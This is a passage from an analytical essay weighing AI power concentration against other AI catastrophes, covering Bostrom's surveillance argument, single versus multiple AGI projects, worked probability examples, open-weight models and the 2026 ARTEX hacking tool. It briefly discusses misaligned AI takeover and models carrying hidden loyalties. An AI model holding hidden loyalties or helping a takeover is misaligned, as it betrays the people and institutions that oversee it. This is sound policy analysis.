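5. **Limits on how much automated force one person can command.** This may do more than anything else on the list to prevent a military coup. It ranks fifth only because its benefits today are smaller and mostly go to people in war zones.

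6. **A share of AI profits for everyone, held by a fund that no leader controls.** This could do the most for poor people, especially if it paid people outside the countries that lead in AI. It comes last because the money would protect them from entrenched control only while they, or somebody who represented them, had the political power to keep it coming.

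## Where preventing power concentration conflicts with preventing other AI disasters

The simplest way to stop people from misusing a dangerous technology is to let fewer people have it. Suppose an AI model could help someone design a virus. Its developer could offer it only to approved laboratories and keep its training methods secret. The government could merge rival developers into one project, so that none had to rush, and the police could watch everybody for signs of an attack. Any of these steps might prevent a disaster, but each would leave a small group with knowledge or abilities that everyone else lacked.

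According to 80,000 Hours, concentrated power might reduce three other dangers. A sole developer would have no competitors and so less reason to skimp on safety, which would make a takeover by misaligned AI less likely. Great powers could not fight one another if one country held all the power. And a terrorist could not easily misuse a capability that only one organisation had. But the struggle for that power could make everyone more reckless, and 80,000 Hours thinks the overall effect on other AI risks is unclear.

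### Bostrom's argument for surveillance and global governance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, suppose anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. No government could have removed all the glass, metal and batteries in time, and a few people would have used the bomb.

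Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless we leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, and no one can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

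Ordinary policing would not be enough. If one person in a million would use a weapon that could destroy a city, there are about 8,000 such people in the world. Police who stopped 99% of them would still miss 80.

Persuading half of the 8,000 to change their minds would reduce the risk by less than half, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. If the number is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on up to 100,000, the chance that 8,000 attackers are enough is about 78%, and the chance that 4,000 are enough is about 72%.

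Bostrom therefore considers a much more intrusive system, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings as they arrive, and officers review anything suspicious. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. Every country would have to take part, because someone could make the virus in any state that refused, perhaps out of respect for privacy. That would require some form of global governance, which could also stop states from using a weapon that rewarded whoever struck first.

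Bostrom gives no overall verdict on whether to build any of this. He acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a captured world government might never let anyone try an alternative. But he thinks waiting for proof of danger would be risky, since the system would take years to build and the warning might come only days before an attack. A system built carefully in calm times could even make tyranny less likely, if it kept a frightened government from building a worse one in a crisis.

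Bostrom himself says that the strength of this case depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

The argument also supports only the power to stop acts that almost everyone opposes, but a camera that can show someone growing a virus can also show someone printing political leaflets. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that surveillance could expose people plotting a coup as well as bioterrorists, but it would not expose plotters who ran the surveillance themselves.

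In practice, Bostrom would start with narrower measures. Governments could let only a few closely monitored companies make DNA, instead of letting anybody buy a machine that does it, and they could require background checks in some laboratories. These measures also put power in fewer hands, but they are far less extreme than making everyone wear a camera.

### One AGI project or several

Some people propose merging all Western AGI development into one project, much as the Manhattan Project brought together American work on the atomic bomb. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how this would affect racing, security and the distribution of power.

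Companies in the West would no longer race one another, which could leave more time for safety. The effect on a race with China is harder to predict. Pooling computing power might give the United States a longer lead, which could let it slow down at the most dangerous moment without falling behind. But China might respond by pooling its own computing power, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips.

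A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it would also be a more tempting target. Bostrom notes that spies inside the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb, though the Soviets would probably have succeeded within another year or two without them.

A single project would more clearly increase the risk of power concentration, because it would remove two protections that competition provides. Rival developers have the expertise to notice a hidden loyalty in someone else's model and a commercial reason to expose it. They also have to sell their best systems or lose customers, which gives everyone else access to advanced AI. A single project could let other companies adapt its models and compete to sell the adapted versions, but its leaders could later withdraw that permission without losing customers to a rival.

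Forethought is very uncertain, but its best guess is that one AI project would be worse than several because of the danger of concentrated power. Part of its reasoning is that governments could regulate the race between Western companies without merging them. That assumption looks less reliable in late 2026, when the main American laws on frontier AI are state laws with small fines. *AI centralization and the one ring*, which deliberately presents only the case against a single project, concedes that separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

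Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a more extreme outcome, in which the first project to build AGI becomes a world government without anyone planning it. If AI research accelerated enough, the project might be able to disarm other countries and prevent them from building similar systems. Its governing board would then decide what happened to everyone else. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government could take it over. Other countries might restrain a government's project by threatening war or withholding parts for chip factories, but they would have less leverage over a large coalition. So the project that shared power most widely among its members could be the hardest for outsiders to restrain.

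### An example with two options

Suppose a government has to choose between distributed and centralised AI development, with these invented probabilities. Under distributed development, there is a 10% chance of another catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a takeover by misaligned AI, and a 3% chance of entrenched control. Under centralised development, the chances are 4% and 12%.

If entrenched control is as bad as the other catastrophe, we can simply add the percentages:

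- Distributed: 10 + 3 = 13
- Centralised: 4 + 12 = 16

Distributed development is better because its total is lower. But if entrenched control is only half as bad, the order changes:

- Distributed: 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 11.5
- Centralised: 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 10

If entrenched control is k times as bad as the other catastrophe, the totals are 10 + 3k for distributed development and 4 + 12k for centralised development. These are equal when k is two-thirds, so anyone comparing the two should prefer distributed development if they put k above two-thirds and centralised development if they put it below.

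The right value of k depends partly on what the other catastrophe is. If rule by a few people wasted half the value of the future, its k relative to human extinction would be 0.5. A regime that lasted for centuries could have a k well above 1 relative to a pandemic that killed 100 million people and then ended.

The choice also depends on how much injustice matters. Someone who thinks domination is a serious wrong, even under rulers who treat people well, will give entrenched control a higher k than someone who looks only at welfare. So someone with the justice priority and someone with the tail-risk priority could agree on all four probabilities, both want to prevent entrenched control, and still choose different options. The bridging claim can't settle this dispute, because both options risk a harm that both people fear.

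The probabilities matter as much as k. If centralising mostly provoked China to race harder, the chance of another catastrophe might fall only to 8%, and centralised development would be better only if k were below about 0.22. If strong checks on the central project cut its chance of entrenched control from 12% to 8%, centralised development would be better for any k below 1.2. People who appear to disagree about values may therefore disagree about how China would respond, or about whether a powerful project would obey its own rules.

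### Open-weight models

The conflict is hardest to resolve for open-weight models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no company or president can cut people off from it, and nobody can withdraw it from an attacker. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) explains that the developer also loses most of its ability to monitor how people use the model or to update its safeguards.

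The attacks of autumn 2026 give some evidence of the downside. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used automated hacking software with either cheap open models or access to closed models bought from illegal resellers.

The best-known of these programs is ARTEX, which can turn any language model into a hacking tool. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that some intrusions took less than three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. The FBI said the program let people with very little technical skill attack several targets at once.

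ARTEX's developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but copies continued to spread. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet by late November, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belonged to security researchers rather than attackers.

In October, hackers attacked the European Commission with a publicly available AI tool, reportedly ARTEX. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, medical reimbursements and other staff services for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking ARTEX to the November outages at banks, airports and Microsoft.

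These attacks show how hard it is to recall a program once people have copied it, and the same is true of a model. They are weaker evidence that open models caused the rise in attacks, because ARTEX is open-source software, not a model, and it works with closed models too. Nobody has published figures on how many attackers used open models or how many of those would have attacked without them. If, for example, 60% used open models and half of those would otherwise have bought access from an illegal reseller, a successful ban on open models would have prevented 30% of the attacks.

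A ban in one country would also do little about models from elsewhere. The Chinese company Moonshot released one of the most capable open models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, that autumn. Moonshot had removed hacking material from the training data, which cut the model's score on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws from 90.5% to 81%. The new model still did better than its predecessor. Anyone with the weights can train the model further and may be able to restore what Moonshot left out.

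Moonshot argues that open models help defenders because more organisations can inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Open models also matter to anyone who can't trust a supplier. A newspaper investigating an AI company, for example, has good reason not to send its notes to that company's servers.

But open weights may spread the ability to do harm more evenly than they spread power in general. Economic and political influence depends on running many copies of a model, which takes computing hardware, whereas someone who wants instructions for making a virus might need only one copy.

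The case for releasing a model therefore depends on what it can do and whether people can defend themselves against it. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within days, but nobody can protect eight billion people from a new virus that quickly. The autumn attacks don't justify banning open models in general, and a ban would give more power to the companies with closed models. But a developer should not publish a model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, even though withholding it leaves that ability with fewer people. When the danger is unclear, waiting a few months is better than releasing the model immediately, because the developer can still publish the weights later but can't take them back.

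### Companies, governments and foreign rivals

Protections against one powerful group can strengthen another. Suppose a law requires a federal licence to train any very large AI model. An agency could deny a licence to a careless developer, but a president could also threaten to deny one to any developer that refused to help with surveillance. If the US government had controlled such licences during its dispute with Anthropic, it might have been able to stop the company from training new models.

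Merging the companies would make this worse because, as Forethought points out, there is only one president, who can supervise one project much more closely than five. With five companies, there are also five that could refuse the president. A licensing law would be safer if an independent commission granted licences according to published safety tests and developers could appeal to a court. This protection would last only as long as the president could not dismiss the commissioners.

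Restraint in democracies could also help an autocracy take the lead in AI, which is one of the likelier ways for a few people to gain control of the future. Bostrom compares this situation to the first nuclear test. Physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom imagines that they had instead found a 1% chance of ignition and needed ten more years to rule it out. The leaders of the Manhattan Project might have tested the bomb anyway, for fear that Germany would get one first.

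The Manhattan Project also shows that work begun out of fear of a rival can continue after the threat has ended. Many of its scientists justified their work by the danger of a German bomb, but they continued after Germany's defeat.

Whether restraint backfires depends on how much it slows the democracies down. Suppose that without limits on government AI, an autocracy has a 20% chance of taking the lead. Entrenched control follows in 30% of the cases where it does, and in 10% of the cases where a democracy leads. Limits would halve the risk in a democracy to 5%, but might give the autocracy a better chance:

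- No limits: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%
- Limits that raise the autocracy's chance to 30%: 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 5% = 12.5%
- Limits that raise it to 40%: 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%

With these invented numbers, limits are worth having as long as the autocracy's chance stays below 36%. Many limits, such as requiring a warrant for location records, would hardly change that chance. A long pause in training would change it a lot, unless rivals agreed to pause too.

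Autocracies may also restrain themselves. AsiaOne reports that in October China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that help find software flaws. These were only draft rules, and a government that kept such tools from foreigners could still use them itself. But the proposal suggests that both sides see some capabilities as too dangerous to spread, which could be a basis for an agreement.

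### Alternatives that concentrate power less

A government could give several trusted bodies access to a dangerous capability instead of limiting it to one organisation or releasing it to everybody. A legislature, an independent auditor and a few rival laboratories might be able to use and test a model that the public could not. Bostrom suggests a surveillance system that works only with permission from several independent parties and shows officials only the information they need.

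Suppose this kind of arrangement led to a 7% chance of another catastrophe and a 4% chance of entrenched control. Its total would be 7 + 4k, which is lower than the total for distributed development if k is below 3, and lower than the total for centralised development if k is above three-eighths. People with very different views about k could therefore agree on it, as long as they all put k between three-eighths and 3.

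There is little evidence that any real arrangement would do this well. If three bodies had to approve a search and each independently had a 10% chance of falling under one leader's control, the chance of all three doing so would be 0.1%. But a leader who could appoint the heads of all three could gain control much more easily. The Soviet Union had three briefcases for authorising a nuclear attack, and the plotters of the August 1991 coup attempt held all three at one point.

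Shared international control would divide power among governments. Forethought suggests that a coalition of democracies should run the first AGI project under a temporary agreement if the project might become a world government. If one member became authoritarian, the others could resist. Each country's share of the votes would be based partly on its population but then fixed, so that no country could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty, because otherwise they might steal the models or attack the project.

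The proposal leaves out most of the world. Forethought argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while including all eight billion would multiply it by only another eighty or so. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. These are reasons to think a coalition would be safer than a global democracy. But billions of people would still be subject to the power of a government they could not vote out, and guarantees would protect them only as long as the coalition chose to keep its word.

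The idea has some historical support. Intelsat, an international organisation for communications satellites, began in 1964 under a temporary agreement, with the United States holding a majority of the votes. The United States gave up that majority when a permanent agreement took effect. But controlling a satellite network could not have allowed it to rule the world, so it had much less to lose by sharing control than a country leading in AI would. After the Second World War, many of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb wanted international control of atomic energy, but governments did not agree to it.

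A third alternative is resilience, making attacks less harmful instead of keeping the means of attack from people. This has the best evidence, at least for cyberattacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen, and that attackers were not exploiting any new weaknesses. AI also helps with repairs. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand security flaws in one month.

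The centre's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. A rural hospital or the city's benefits office may not be able to hire people to install a thousand software fixes, as a large bank can. Paying for their security would protect people who depend on public services and make a hostile takeover of government systems harder.

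For pandemics, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends ultraviolet lights that disinfect indoor air, stockpiles of protective equipment, and systems that detect new pathogens early. These would help against a virus regardless of who made it, and they don't require anyone to watch what people do at home. They have not yet been tested in an engineered pandemic, so the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for fixing software.

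Resilience can't replace restriction everywhere, because some weapons may have no good defence. Nuclear weapons may be one example, and governments have restricted the materials for them as well as monitoring people. Uranium and plutonium suitable for bombs are hard to make, and treaties have helped to keep the number of nuclear-armed states down to nine, but this leaves nine governments with a weapon that everybody else has to fear.
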